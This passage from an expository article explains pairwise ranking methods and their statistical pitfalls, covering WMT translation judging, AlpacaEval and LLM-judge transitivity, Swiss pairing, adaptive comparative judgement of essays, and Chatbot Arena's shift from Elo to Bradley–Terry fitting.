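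Each new pair consisted of one system, such as the one with the highest variance, and an opponent drawn at random, with a probability that fell as the gap between their estimates grew. An opponent one point away was 37% as likely to be drawn as one with an equal estimate, and an opponent two points away was 14% as likely. Early on, all the estimates were similar, so the choice was almost uniform. By the last fifth of the labels, most matches were between neighbours in the ranking.

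Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the method on ten language pairs from 2013. They measured how often each method correctly predicted a win, loss or tie in 2,000 new labels. The table gives the results for labels from researchers, who agreed with each other more than paid crowdworkers did:

| Labels used | Average over opponents | Hopkins and May's model | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46.0% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
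| 800 | 47.5% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| 1,600 | 48.1% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| 3,200 | 49.2% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

Even always predicting the most common result for each pair would score only 52.5%, because judges disagree and the better system doesn't win on every sentence. TrueSkill with 1,600 labels did about as well as averaging with 3,200, but by 6,400 labels its advantage had almost disappeared. TrueSkill chose its own pairs in this test while the other methods received random ones, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better scoring and how much from better pairs. Hopkins and May's model did better with researchers' labels on a different measure, which rewards accurate probabilities.

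Sakaguchi and colleagues could sort the 13 French–English systems into statistically distinct groups with 25,000 labels, less than a third of the 80,000 that WMT had collected. The groups differed slightly from the official ones, which came from the averaged score. The risks of choosing close matches became a major controversy in school assessment.

Another of their experiments measured how much information the ten pairwise labels from one screen of five translations provide. TrueSkill's accuracy was 47.9% when trained on 400 separate pairs and 45.9% when trained on 400 pairs from rankings of five, which take only 40 screens to collect. With 400 screens, accuracy was 49.2%. Ranking five translations therefore provides more information than comparing two, but less than ten separate comparisons would.

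### From ranking to rating

WMT still used rankings in 2016 but has since moved to rating translations on a fixed scale. Low agreement was one of the problems with ranking. According to *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, judges often disagreed even with their own earlier answers when shown the same pair again. Ranking also became impractical when the contest moved from single sentences to whole documents, since five translated documents do not fit comfortably on a screen. A win rate also shows only how a system compares with that year's entrants, while an average rating gives some idea of how good its translations are.

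By 2024, WMT was using Error Span Annotation, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The judge sees one translation, marks each error as minor or major, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Because the judge sees no partner translation, side-by-side effects cannot occur.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reintroduced partners, testing a version in which judges see several translations of a document together but still score each one separately. Professional translators judged nine English–Japanese systems and a human translation, with one to four translations on a screen. Showing three at once cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average disagreement between two judges fell from 20 to 17 points.

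Zouhar and colleagues also measured how neighbours affect a system's score by comparing its scores on screens with stronger and weaker neighbours. A stronger neighbour lowered the score by about 0.5 points on average, with estimates between 0.2 and 1.4. Forced choices would leave this effect in the score, but averaging separate ratings largely removes it, because random draws give every system nearly the same mix of neighbours and so shift every score by nearly the same amount.

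The number of translations on the screen affected scores more than their quality did. The ten entries averaged 72.9 points when judges saw one translation at a time and 76.9 when they saw three. Judges who saw three also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. A shift that affects every system equally doesn't change the ranking, but it does mean that scores from different layouts can't be compared directly.

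The human translation was no longer an unusually strong partner. On screens showing three translations, it averaged 81.3 points, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 83.2 and Algharb, a specialised translation system, at 82.6. WMT (2026) adopted contrastive judging for this year's contest and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the released data cover 102,060 judged items and 48 systems. Its own entry was a reference set selected from machine translations.

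The WMT organisers also gave up sampling all systems equally. They planned to show judges every system at first and then gradually sample the weaker ones less. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) analyses rules of this kind. One rule chooses each system with probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so with ten systems the leader gets 34% of the judgements and the last gets 3%. The paper proves that this allocation is best if all systems' scores are equally noisy and errors near the top matter most, in a specific sense.

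With uneven sampling, a system's average again depends partly on what it happened to be drawn with. If the early documents are harder than the later ones, systems that drop out early end up with unfairly low averages. The paper corrects for this by estimating each document's difficulty and each system's quality, then predicting the missing scores before averaging. A similar problem arises on contrastive screens, because the leading systems are shown beside stronger ones as the weak systems drop out. If a stronger neighbour lowers a system's score by only about half a point, this should rarely change the ranking, except among systems that are already nearly level.

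## AlpacaEval: one fixed baseline, a round robin or Swiss pairing

AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, compares every system with the same partner, whereas WMT compares each translation system with many rivals. A language model judges AlpacaEval's comparisons. Adding a new system requires only one set of comparisons and doesn't change the other systems' scores.

### One partner for every system

The system under test answers AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, such as requests for information or code. For each instruction, the judge compares the system's answer with a baseline system's answer, presented in random order, and gives the probability that the tested system's answer is better. The AlpacaEval documentation defines a system's score as the average of these probabilities. The baseline was text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, in the first version and GPT-4 Turbo in the second.

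With 20 systems, one of them the baseline, the comparison graph is a star with 19 pairs and no cycles, so the results can't show whether another baseline would change the ranking.

The judge also favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo for either concise or detailed answers and compared them with its standard answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%. They correct for this with a logistic regression that has terms for the system, the difference in length and the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives a "length-controlled" win rate, which varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% in the same test.

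Dubois and colleagues point out that the fitted regression can predict the win rate between any two systems on the leaderboard. That prediction assumes that the two systems' own terms carry over to a pair the judge never compared, and data from a star design can't test this assumption.

### Measuring non-transitivity

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected the missing pairs. They took 20 systems that also appear on Chatbot Arena and used Arena's human votes as the reference. GPT-4 Turbo judged all 190 pairs on AlpacaEval's instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged a selection of them. They ran each comparison twice in each presentation order and averaged the four preferences. That comes to about 612,000 judgements for GPT-4 Turbo alone.

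A judge's preferences among three answers are transitive if some ranking, with ties allowed, agrees with all three pairwise verdicts. The hard measure of non-transitivity is the percentage of instructions for which no such ranking exists. Xu and colleagues count an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Each verdict can be a win, loss or tie, so there are 27 possible combinations, and 14 of them fit no ranking. Only two of the 14 are outright cycles, and the other 12 include at least one tie.

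The tie band can create violations where none exist. Suppose responses A, B and C have Bradley–Terry scores of 0.08, 0 and −0.08. A beats B 52% of the time, and B beats C equally often. Both results count as ties, but A beats C 54% of the time, which counts as a win. The measure records a violation even though one score per response fits all three results exactly.

The soft measure uses the size of the preferences. For each pair in a triple, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the preference from the other two pairs. The measure then compares the predicted preference q with the observed preference p using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from p and q to their midpoint. The soft score for an instruction is the mean divergence over the three pairs, which is zero only if the model fits exactly.

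A judge can be transitive and still get a high soft score. Suppose it ranks A above B above C and gives the better answer a 99% chance of winning in every pair. A and B then have the same chance of beating C, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even contest between them. This judge would score about 0.13 with natural logarithms, which is as high as most of GPT-4 Turbo's scores. The soft measure therefore tests fit to the Bradley–Terry formula as well as transitivity.

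Xu and colleagues chose four triples that differ in how close the systems are. In the table, "cycles" is the hard measure without the tie band.

| AlpacaEval win rates of the three systems | GPT-4 Turbo: hard | Cycles | Soft | GPT-3.5 Turbo: hard | Cycles | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 25.6% | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.259 |
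| 29.7%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.263 |
| 26.5%, 25.6%, 22.1% | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

GPT-4 Turbo was least consistent when all three systems were close. Each row covers only one triple, but across all 1,140 possible triples both measures also peaked where the gaps were small.

As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo broke transitivity on over a fifth of instructions, however far apart the systems were. Yet it produced few cycles, whereas coin flips would produce them on 25% of instructions. It mostly chose by position, so averaging its preferences over the two answer orders left many near-ties. A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle.

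Newer judges vary widely on these measures. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on school texts and student essays, and found a cycle rate of 0.0% for every judge. Most of the transitivity violations were two ties and a win, as in the example with scores of 0.08, 0 and −0.08. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, non-transitivity had no statistically significant correlation with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking.

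*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also traced most violations to ties. For Llama 3.1 70B, breaking ties with the judge's probabilities cut the share of small response sets with a violation from 15.2% to 4.4%.

Outright cycles are more common in some tasks than in others. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models judged the coherence of summaries, and only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, but each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples.

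### How much comes from presentation order

Xu and colleagues call an instruction consistent if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. For GPT-4 Turbo and the closest triple, 217 of the 805 instructions were consistent, and only one of these was non-transitive. The other 67 non-transitive instructions were among the 588 where order changed at least one verdict.

Order did not necessarily cause all 67. When answers are similar in quality, their ranking is more likely to flip when their order is swapped, and violations are also more likely for other reasons. In a second test, averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with using a single order drawn at random, with the smallest reduction for the closest triple. Some of the reduction may also come from averaging out random variation between calls.

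Averaging can't remove every effect of order, because it can turn a small preference into a tie. Suppose the verdicts on A–B and B–C both reverse when the order is swapped, so they average out to ties, but A beats C in both orders. The hard measure still counts this as a violation. For the closest triple, the share of violations due to order could therefore be anywhere from under a fifth to nearly all.

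Xu and colleagues attribute the rest to the judge's reasoning, which may apply different criteria to different pairs. In the closest triple, only one violation is free of order effects, and it is among the 217 consistent instructions. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria without the reasoning lowered the number only to 64.

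For rankings of whole systems, preferences averaged over all 805 instructions matter more. For these averages, the mean soft score was 0.00054 with one random order and one call, and 0.00040 with both orders and two calls per order. About a quarter of the inconsistency therefore came from order and random variation between calls.

The remainder is small, corresponding to a typical gap of two to three percentage points between observed and predicted win rates. The limited number of instructions could by itself produce gaps of one to two points, so pair-specific effects do not account for all of the remainder.

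### Twenty baselines without a cycle

Xu and colleagues found no outright cycles among the 20 systems' average win rates. When they used a single random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. Cycles between whole systems were still rare.

Yet the ranking depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, and only four systems had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of systems had the same rank in any two rankings.

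The ranking can change with the baseline even without cycles, as in the earlier example with four responses. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. The two therefore tie when GPT-4o is the baseline, but GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is.

Keeping the same rank 20 times is also a demanding test. Moving one system by five places changes the ranks of five others. Three systems on AlpacaEval had win rates of 14.2%, 14.4% and 14.7%, each with a standard error of roughly one point, so small random differences could easily reorder them.

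The order within each pair of systems is much more stable. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* compared the results from 22 baselines with those from a round robin of the same systems, using five newer judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, a baseline ordered only about 5% of pairs differently from the round robin, on average.

### What the round robin gained

Xu and colleagues scored the 20 systems by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the full round robin. On a full round robin, this gives the same order as average win rates, so any improvement comes from the extra partners and not from the formula. They compared the results with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena:

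| Method | Rank correlation with human votes | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length control | 95.0% | 17 |
| Round robin, length control | 96.4% | 13 |

The round robin required ten times as many labelled pairs as the fixed baseline and corrected a net five pairs, or four with length control. Applying length control to the fixed baseline corrected 18 pairs and required no new judgements.

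The four length-controlled corrections are also fragile, since a slightly different set of instructions could have reversed any of them. They put GPT-4 Turbo above Yi Large, Claude 2 above Mistral Medium, and both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet above Qwen1.5 72B. The round-robin Elo gaps for these pairs are 1, 1, 9 and 2 points, respectively. A one-point gap means a predicted win rate of 50.1%, and a nine-point gap means 51.3%.

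Xu and colleagues showed that, without length control, the round robin stayed ahead when they drew random subsets of the 20 systems. This checks that the gain doesn't depend on one or two of them, but it provides no evidence about systems outside the 20.

Two other results show that a gain of 1.4 points means little. Length control raised the correlation from 94% to 98% in Dubois and colleagues' test on 38 systems, and even that larger gain had a p-value of 0.07. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 90.8% for length-controlled AlpacaEval on a different set of 20 systems and an earlier human ranking. Changing the systems and the human ranking therefore moved the correlation by 4.2 points, three times the gain from the round robin.

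The newer judges in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* provide a better test. They compared every pair of 22 systems on the 750 prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2.0. The table gives the correlation with human votes as Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 22 systems.

| Judge | Round robin | Average over 22 baselines | o3 as baseline |
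|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257 |

The round robin was hardly better than the average baseline, and for one judge it was slightly worse. Its advantage over o3 as a baseline was large. A round robin therefore seems to act mainly as insurance against a badly chosen baseline. (The paper's tables differ by up to 0.07 on the results for the worst baselines, which is too little to change this conclusion.)

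A very strong baseline is a poor choice for ranking other systems because it wins too often. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat all the other systems on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts provide little information about how the other systems rank against each other. A very weak baseline is also a poor choice because it loses too often.

The same pattern appeared on AlpacaEval's instructions, with 11 systems and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The fixed-baseline ranking ordered one of the 55 pairs of systems differently from the round robin when the baseline was Mixtral 8x22B, six when it was an early GPT-4 Turbo, and 11 when it was Falcon 40B, a much weaker model.

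One-baseline benchmarks remain in use. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* compares each of 72 systems with a GPT-4 model from March 2023. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, offers AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard hasn't been updated since December 2024. Today's leading systems would probably beat GPT-4 Turbo on most instructions, which makes it a poor baseline for ranking them.

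### Swiss pairing

Swiss pairing gives each system several partners without requiring a label for every pair. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses a typical version to rank 150 documents at a time, with a language model as the judge. The first round pairs the documents at random. Each later round pairs documents whose win counts so far are closest, avoiding rematches.

Winners then meet other winners, which pushes everyone's share of wins towards 50%, so the scores have to adjust for partner strength.

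Xu and colleagues' version, Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), adds one system at a time to a ranked list. A match is a comparison on the full set of instructions. If the list already has s systems, the new one plays log₂(s) matches, rounded up, with a minimum of one:

1. The new system plays a randomly chosen system from the list.
2. The program refits the Bradley–Terry scores of the list and the new system.
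3. The new system plays the system with the closest score that it hasn't yet met.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the new system has played all its matches.

Suppose 19 systems have scores from 0 to 3.6 in steps of 0.2, and a new system's true score is 2.5. The new system plays five matches instead of 19. If its first opponent has a score of 1.0, it should win about 82% of the time, which already puts its estimated score near 2.5. Its next four opponents are then the systems at 2.4, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.8.

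The new system is never compared with the top four systems, or with any of the weaker ones except the random first opponent and the two just below it. If it has an unusual weakness against one of those 14 systems, its score won't reflect that weakness. SWIM also doesn't go back to compare two older systems that never met. A misleading first match does less harm, because the new system will then win or lose more than expected against its next opponents, and refitting will change its score.

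For 20 systems, SWIM labels 65 pairs, compared with 19 for a fixed baseline and 190 for a round robin. The graph of those 65 pairs has 46 independent cycles, while the fixed baseline's star graph has none. The savings over a round robin grow as systems are added, and the thousandth system needs ten matches instead of 999.

In Xu and colleagues' tests without length control, SWIM's correlation with human votes was nearly identical to the round robin's. *PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, also found that four Swiss rounds gave a ranking highly consistent with a round robin's at about half the cost. Swiss pairing saves less when the pool is small. *DR-Arena* (2026) runs four rounds after a random start among six research agents, so it covers at least 12 of the 15 possible pairs.

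Agreement with a round robin is easiest when pair-specific effects are small, as they were for GPT-4 Turbo's average win rates, and the choice of partners matters more when they are large. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for jokes by language models, favours the least-used partners among systems of similar strength. This spreads each system's matches over more of its neighbours but still rarely pairs strong systems with weak ones. In SWIM, 19 of the 65 pairs come from the random first draw, and these include most of the direct comparisons between systems far apart in strength.

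## School essays paired adaptively and the dispute over their reliability

One method for assessing school work also starts with Swiss pairing. In comparative judgement, teachers or examiners choose the better of two pieces of work, and software fits the Bradley–Terry model to their choices. Because the judges only compare, it doesn't matter how strict each one is. But the method needs many comparisons. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, cite a meta-analysis in which a reliability of 0.70 required at least 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 required 37.

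Alastair Pollitt, a British assessment researcher, designed adaptive comparative judgement to reduce this number. It pairs essays whose current estimated scores are close, much as TrueSkill did with translation systems. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes an early trial in which 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of design work. After four Swiss rounds, the software estimated a score for each portfolio and paired portfolios whose scores were about 0.67 logits (units of log-odds) apart, a gap at which the stronger one should win about two times in three.

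Close pairs are informative because their results are uncertain. If p is the chance that the first essay wins, the information in one comparison is p(1 − p). An even match gives the maximum of 0.25. A gap of 0.67 logits gives 90% of the maximum, and a pair in which one essay wins 99% of the time gives 4%.

### A reliability of 0.97

*Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) tested the method for AQA, an English exam board. Twenty-three teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays on flood management. After three Swiss rounds, the software used the estimated scores to choose pairs. The judges made 3,519 comparisons, about 12.5 per essay, which covered at most 2.2% of the possible pairs. The reliability was 0.97. In an earlier study of a similar question, the marks two markers gave using an ordinary mark scheme correlated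 at only 0.59.

The figure of 0.97 is the scale separation reliability (SSR), an estimate of how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays. The formula is

SSR = (V − E) / V,

where V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors. The geography scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 logits and a typical standard error of 0.81. V is therefore 24.6, E is 0.66 and the SSR is 0.97.

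A standard deviation of 4.96 logits is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better essay should win at least about 99% of the time in half of all pairs. Yet the scores correlated at only 0.63 with the real exam marks. If judges and markers had valued the same qualities, the correlation should have been about 0.76, given reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.59. Either the two groups looked for different things, as Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest, or 0.97 was too high.

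### How adaptive pairing stretches the scores

The SSR is accurate only if E captures all the error in the scores. Adaptive pairing adds an error that E misses. Suppose that 100 essays are equally good and the judges choose at random:

1. In the first round, 50 essays win and 50 lose, purely by luck. The winners get higher estimated scores.
2. The software then pairs essays with similar scores, so winners meet winners and losers meet losers.
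3. The new results can change the order within each half, but they say nothing about the gap between the halves. The only evidence on that gap is still the first round, in which one side won every comparison.

In this extreme version, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between the halves is infinite, no matter how many rounds follow. With random pairing, each later round would include about 25 comparisons between the halves, and each side would win about half of them. After 12 rounds, the first-round winners would have won about 188 of 325 such comparisons. If every essay in a half had the same score, this would imply a gap of only 0.3 logits.

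Real algorithms are less extreme. In a Swiss tournament, an essay that wins and then loses has the same record as one that loses and then wins, so some essays from the two halves are later paired. But essays that end up far apart by luck are rarely paired, so few later results can correct the mistake.

If a lucky essay were paired at random, it would win about half of its later comparisons against average essays, and its score would fall. If it is paired with other lucky essays that have high scores, the model predicts that it will win half the time, so winning half leaves its score high. The standard errors remain small because each essay's partners have scores close to its own. The SSR therefore goes up, because V rises and E does not.

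Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, demonstrated the problem by simulation in 2015. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that adaptive pairing could produce an SSR above 0.8 even from random judgements, which have a true reliability of zero. An SSR of 0.8 means the variance of the scores is five times what their standard errors alone would produce.

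### The same essays with adaptive and random partners

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real data. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore ran an experiment with English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, describe the design and reanalyse the data. Two separate panels of examiners judged the same 150 essays:

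| | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores (logits) | 4.65 | 1.77 |
| Reported SSR | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The judges from the adaptive panel also compared 20 of the essays in a nearly complete round robin, which showed how much adaptive pairing had stretched the scale. Correcting for the stretching lowered the reliability of the adaptive scores from 0.97 to 0.84.

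That is still higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have brought a real gain. However, the panels had different members, the adaptive panel made slightly more comparisons, and the correction depends on 20 essays. Vitello and Bramley also found that scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than those from adaptive pairing, both for the essay the panels had judged and for a different one.

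The reliability of 0.97 was implausibly high. The results from random pairing imply that the true scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits, the square root of 0.72 × 1.77². Even if all 14.4 adaptive comparisons per essay had been between equally good essays, each essay would have received only 14.4 × 0.25 = 3.6 units of information, giving a squared standard error of 1/3.6, or 0.28. The highest possible reliability would then be 2.25 / (2.25 + 0.28) = 0.89.

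Hamilton and Tawn also point out that the SSR was higher for the adaptive data alone than for all the data combined, even though the combined data had more than twice as many comparisons per essay.

The company that ran Pollitt's software, Digital Assess, found a similar problem when two teams ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. According to Kimbell, the SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Some of this gap may reflect real disagreement between the teams about what makes a good essay. In two mathematics studies that used the same algorithm, separate teams' rankings correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR of about 0.9.

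### Pollitt's defence and the revised algorithm

Pollitt's defence depended on how much the essays differ. If the true standard deviation were 5 logits, early luck would matter little and a reliability of 0.97 could be genuine. But he took the standard deviation for his simulations from earlier adaptive studies. This is circular, because adaptive pairing may have inflated the spread of scores in those studies too.

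Digital Assess acknowledged the problem. Two of its researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, simulated sessions with 100 items and 40 rounds. The SSR was too high in the first ten rounds under every setting, and adaptive pairing made the inflation worse when the true scores were close together. They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 logits apart and running at least 15 rounds, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5 logits. RM Education later bought the algorithm and adopted these recommendations in its product, RM Compare.

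In conversations with Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 logits and 15 rounds would remove the inflation. But Bramley asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth it, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more rounds.

The information formula suggests that the answer depends on the spread of the true scores. The table gives the average information per comparison as a percentage of the information from an even match, assuming that the true scores follow a bell curve and the software's estimates are accurate.

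| Standard deviation of true scores | Random partners | Partners 1.5 logits apart | Partners 0.67 logits apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 logits | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 6.6 logits | 17% | 60% | 90% |

Rangel-Smith and Lynch associated a standard deviation of 6.6 with expert judges and 1.9 with inexperienced judges, while Bramley considered 1.9 realistic. At 1.9, the safer algorithm collects only about a fifth more information than random pairing. Most of the original algorithm's advantage came from the very close matches that caused the inflation. At 6.6, the safer algorithm collects more than three times as much information as random pairing. This larger gain fits Rangel-Smith and Lynch's finding that adaptive pairing needed about ten fewer rounds when judges could distinguish the items well.

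Adaptive pairing is still in use. *Beyond reliability* (Egelandsdal and Færstad, 2026) tested RM Compare on university law exams. According to the company's own account, *What the latest ACJ research means for real‑world assessment* (RM Compare, 2026), reliability was high and most candidates got the same grade as in ordinary marking or an adjacent one. Agreement with separate grades is better evidence than the SSR, because it doesn't depend on the pairing algorithm.

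RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* also cites strong split-half reliability, the measure that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used for sentiment words. But if both halves come from the same adaptive session, they are not independent, because earlier results from each half help determine the pairs in the other. Two separate sessions, as in the International Baccalaureate study, provide a stricter test.

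### Correcting the estimates instead

Hamilton and Tawn argue for keeping adaptive pairing and changing how analysts estimate the scores. They show that a given set of results leads to the same maximum-likelihood scores whether the pairs were random or adaptive. But adaptive pairing produces extreme sets of results more often. When two strong essays are paired, one must win, and beating a strong partner raises its score sharply.

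Analysts usually adjust the scores to prevent infinite values. The most common adjustment pulls an essay's score towards the average by an amount that depends on its share of wins. This works when partners are random, but when they are chosen adaptively, even the best essays win not much more than half of their comparisons, so the adjustment has little effect.

Hamilton and Tawn prefer a method that treats every essay as having also beaten, and lost to, every other essay a tiny fraction of a time. In their main version, these fractions add up to 0.3 wins and 0.3 losses per essay. In effect, this adds a lightly weighted tie between every pair of essays to the comparison graph, linking essays that were never compared.

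On the adaptive GCSE data, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.60 logits with no adjustment, 3.76 with the common adjustment and 1.91 with the faint round robin. Raising the extra wins and losses from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced it to 1.43, in line with the combined data. But the same setting reduced the standard deviation under random pairing too much, to 1.15. The right strength of adjustment therefore depends on the pairing rule and on the true spread of scores, which an analyst usually doesn't know.

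Their second correction uses simulation, with these steps:

1. Estimate the scores from the real results.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the whole session many times, using the same pairing rule and the same first-round pairs.
3. Estimate the scores again from each simulated session and measure how far they have moved on average.
4. Subtract that movement from the original estimates.

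If an essay's original score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.8, the corrected score is 2.2. In tests with 100 simulated essays and Swiss pairing, this correction removed almost all the bias. Hamilton and Tawn could not try it on the GCSE essays because the exact pairing algorithm was not available.

Verhavert and colleagues prevent the stretching by fixing the partners' scores in advance. Judges first compare a reference set of essays with largely random pairing. They then compare each new essay only with reference essays, starting with one from the middle of the set and moving to those closest to the new essay's current estimate. A lucky win can still raise the new essay's score, but it can't change the reference scores, so errors don't build on each other. In a real assessment and a simulation, this method needed fewer comparisons than largely random pairing, with no loss of accuracy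 and no increase in spread.

Including some random pairs also helps. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove that adaptive estimates converge on the true scores if the software sometimes picks a pair at random. But this guarantee applies in the long run, and school assessments usually have few comparisons per essay. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 comparisons per essay, more than three times the number in the AQA study, based on simulations that chose nearly all pairs at random.

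### A narrow range of partners

These corrections assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, so they account for luck but not for pair-specific effects. For example, a fluent essay with a thin argument might beat weak essays almost every time because its fluency impresses the judge, but lose to well-argued essays more often than its score predicts because the comparison exposes the gaps in its reasoning. Random partners would include both kinds, so the score would reflect its results across the whole pool. With adaptive pairing, its score settles at the level where it wins about half of its comparisons with similarly rated essays, regardless of how it would do against the rest.

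Adding more partners of the same kind doesn't solve this. If an essay's pair-specific effects have variance σ² and the effects with any two of its partners have correlation ρ, their average over s partners has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/s].

With 15 partners and no correlation, this is 0.07σ². With a correlation of 0.3, which could arise if all the partners share the same strengths, it is 0.35σ², and adding more similar partners cannot bring it below 0.3σ².

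Close pairing can also distort the whole scale, because the gap between a very good essay and a very poor one is then estimated by adding up many small gaps. In Chatbot Arena, votes separated related models more sharply than their scores predicted. If judges did the same with essays of similar quality, ten steps that should each be 0.4 logits might each be estimated at 0.5. The total would be 5 logits instead of 4, and the predicted odds that the best essay beats the worst would be 148 to 1 instead of 55 to 1. Comparing the best and worst essays directly would reveal the error, but adaptive pairing avoids such comparisons because their results seem obvious.

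Consistency checks might not reveal it either. If all 3,519 comparisons in the AQA study were between different pairs, its comparison graph had 2,956 independent cycles. But from the fourth round on, the software paired essays with similar scores, so most of the cycles test whether neighbouring scores agree, and far fewer test the distance between the top and bottom of the scale. Software can avoid this by selecting the essay that most needs another label and drawing its partner at random.

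## Chatbot Arena: uneven sampling and reweighting

Chatbot Arena also samples pairs unevenly, partly to learn more from each vote and partly to show visitors good answers. It then tries to correct for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes any prompt, and the platform shows answers from two models without naming them. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can vote that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. LMSYS, a research organisation, launched the site in 2023. A company now runs it under the name Arena, formerly LMArena.

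### From Elo updates to a single fit

LMSYS first used Elo scores. As with the word norms, these scores depend on the order of the votes. If two models start with equal scores and each beats the other once, the more recent winner ranks higher.

This makes sense in chess, where players improve, but less so for chatbots. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that most models don't change and that the platform has the full record of votes. LMSYS had stabilised the scores by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and averaging the results, but the confidence intervals were too wide. In December 2023, LMSYS switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The ranking hardly changed. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that Elo scores do not converge to the true scores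 even when true scores exist, whereas scores from the single fit do.

### Choosing pairs and weighting votes

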